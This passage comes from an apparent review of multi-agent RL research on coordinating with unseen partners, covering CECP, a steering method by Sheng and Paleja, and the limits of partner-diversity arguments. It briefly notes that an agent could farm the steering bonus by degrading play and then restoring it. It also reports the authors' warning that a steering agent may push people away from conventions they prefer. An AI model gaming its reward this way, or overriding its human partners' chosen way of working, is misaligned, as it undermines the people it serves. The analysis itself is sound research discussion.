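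The cooperator also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, and its cross-play scores fell without this task. Zhang and colleagues tested the version without it only with other agents, not with people. The task seems to make the cooperator pay attention to its partner. A simple classifier could tell from the numbers in CECP's memory whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy rose as the episode went on. The same test on CEC's memory showed no such improvement. In one situation, CECP also added its onion to the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but walked to a fuller pot if the partner was weak, to make sure of at least one soup.

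It is harder to judge how much of the gain over CEC comes from the partners, because CECP also adds a prediction task and takes seven times as many training steps, with three billion each for six partners and a cooperator. The foraging result is the clearest evidence that the partners help, because CEC already handled the new places there. CECP's performance did not depend on a high diversity score. Averaged over the standard kitchens, the Jensen-Shannon divergence of its population was 0.30, slightly below that of fictitious co-play (0.31) and well below CoMeDi's (0.43).

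### Steering the team

A cooperator that has learned to adapt may still wait for a partner who is also waiting, like the two followers in the landmark game that swap places forever. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, propose that the cooperator should lead the team towards a good way of playing. Their method has three stages:

1. Five teams learn the game by self-play. Besides the task reward, agents earn a bonus for rare actions, as in maximum entropy, and another for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely.
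2. A network learns to tell from the last 20 steps which of the five teams is playing.
3. The cooperator trains with frozen members of these teams and earns a bonus whenever play comes to resemble a better team.

If the network gives team $m$ probability $p_t(m)$ at step $t$, and $S(m)$ is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the steering bonus is

$$\max\big(Q_{t+10}-Q_t,\,0\big),\qquad Q_t=\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

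Suppose there are two teams, with qualities 1 and 0.2. If the probability of the better team rises from 0.3 to 0.8 within ten steps, $Q$ rises from 0.44 to 0.84 and the bonus is 0.4, half of which counts towards the reward. Since there is no penalty when $Q$ falls, an agent could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by letting play get worse and then improving it.

Thirty people tested the method, ten playing alone with an agent and twenty playing in pairs with one. They played in three kitchens, with the steering agent, a maximum-entropy agent and GAMMA as alternative partners. The steering agent scored significantly higher in four of the twelve comparisons. In Pipeline, a kitchen that requires a long chain of hand-overs, single players scored 251 points with it, 217 with the maximum-entropy agent and 174 with GAMMA. In a three-player Forced Coordination, pairs scored 479 with the steering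 agent, 435 with the maximum-entropy agent and 423 with GAMMA. The game waited for every player before each step, so differences in speed could not affect play.

These results don't isolate the effect of steering. In the three-player Pipeline, the first stage's follow-up bonus alone raised an ordinary training algorithm's score from 105 to 156 points, before any steering. The method also still needs a partner pool, and Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that it can only steer towards ways of playing that the pool contains. If people prefer another way, the agent may steer them away from it. Sheng and Paleja warn that such an agent could disrupt coordination that two people have already worked out.

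### Which part of the coverage argument survives

The coverage argument assumes that every stranger resembles some training partner, but a cooperator can avoid failures caused by unfamiliar states without this. In Forced Coordination, agents that had trained only with their own copies worked almost as well with strangers as with those copies once they had practised from the right starting points. They only needed to know how to continue from the state in which the stranger had left the kitchen. The designer still has to cover the states that strangers bring about, but random actions and generated kitchens can produce many of these without anyone guessing who the strangers will be.

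The assumption holds up much better for clashing conventions. Agents that had seen many states or many tasks, but too few ways of playing, failed when recipes were hidden, when there was a choice between two colours, and when four goals could be divided in 24 ways. Coordination Ring has both problems, unfamiliar states and clashing conventions, and Counter Circuit has them to a lesser degree. Most studies with people use these two kitchens, which makes their results hard to interpret. When training with a varied population beats self-play there, the cooperator may have learned to recognise different partners, or it may only have seen more varied states. The same doubt applies to the early checkpoints in fictitious co-play.

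One experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. A designer would record the states that arise while a cooperator trains with a varied population, then train a second agent with a copy of itself, starting from those states. If the second agent does as well as the first with unfamiliar partners, the population helped because of the states it produced. Any remaining advantage for the first agent would measure what it learned from the partners themselves.
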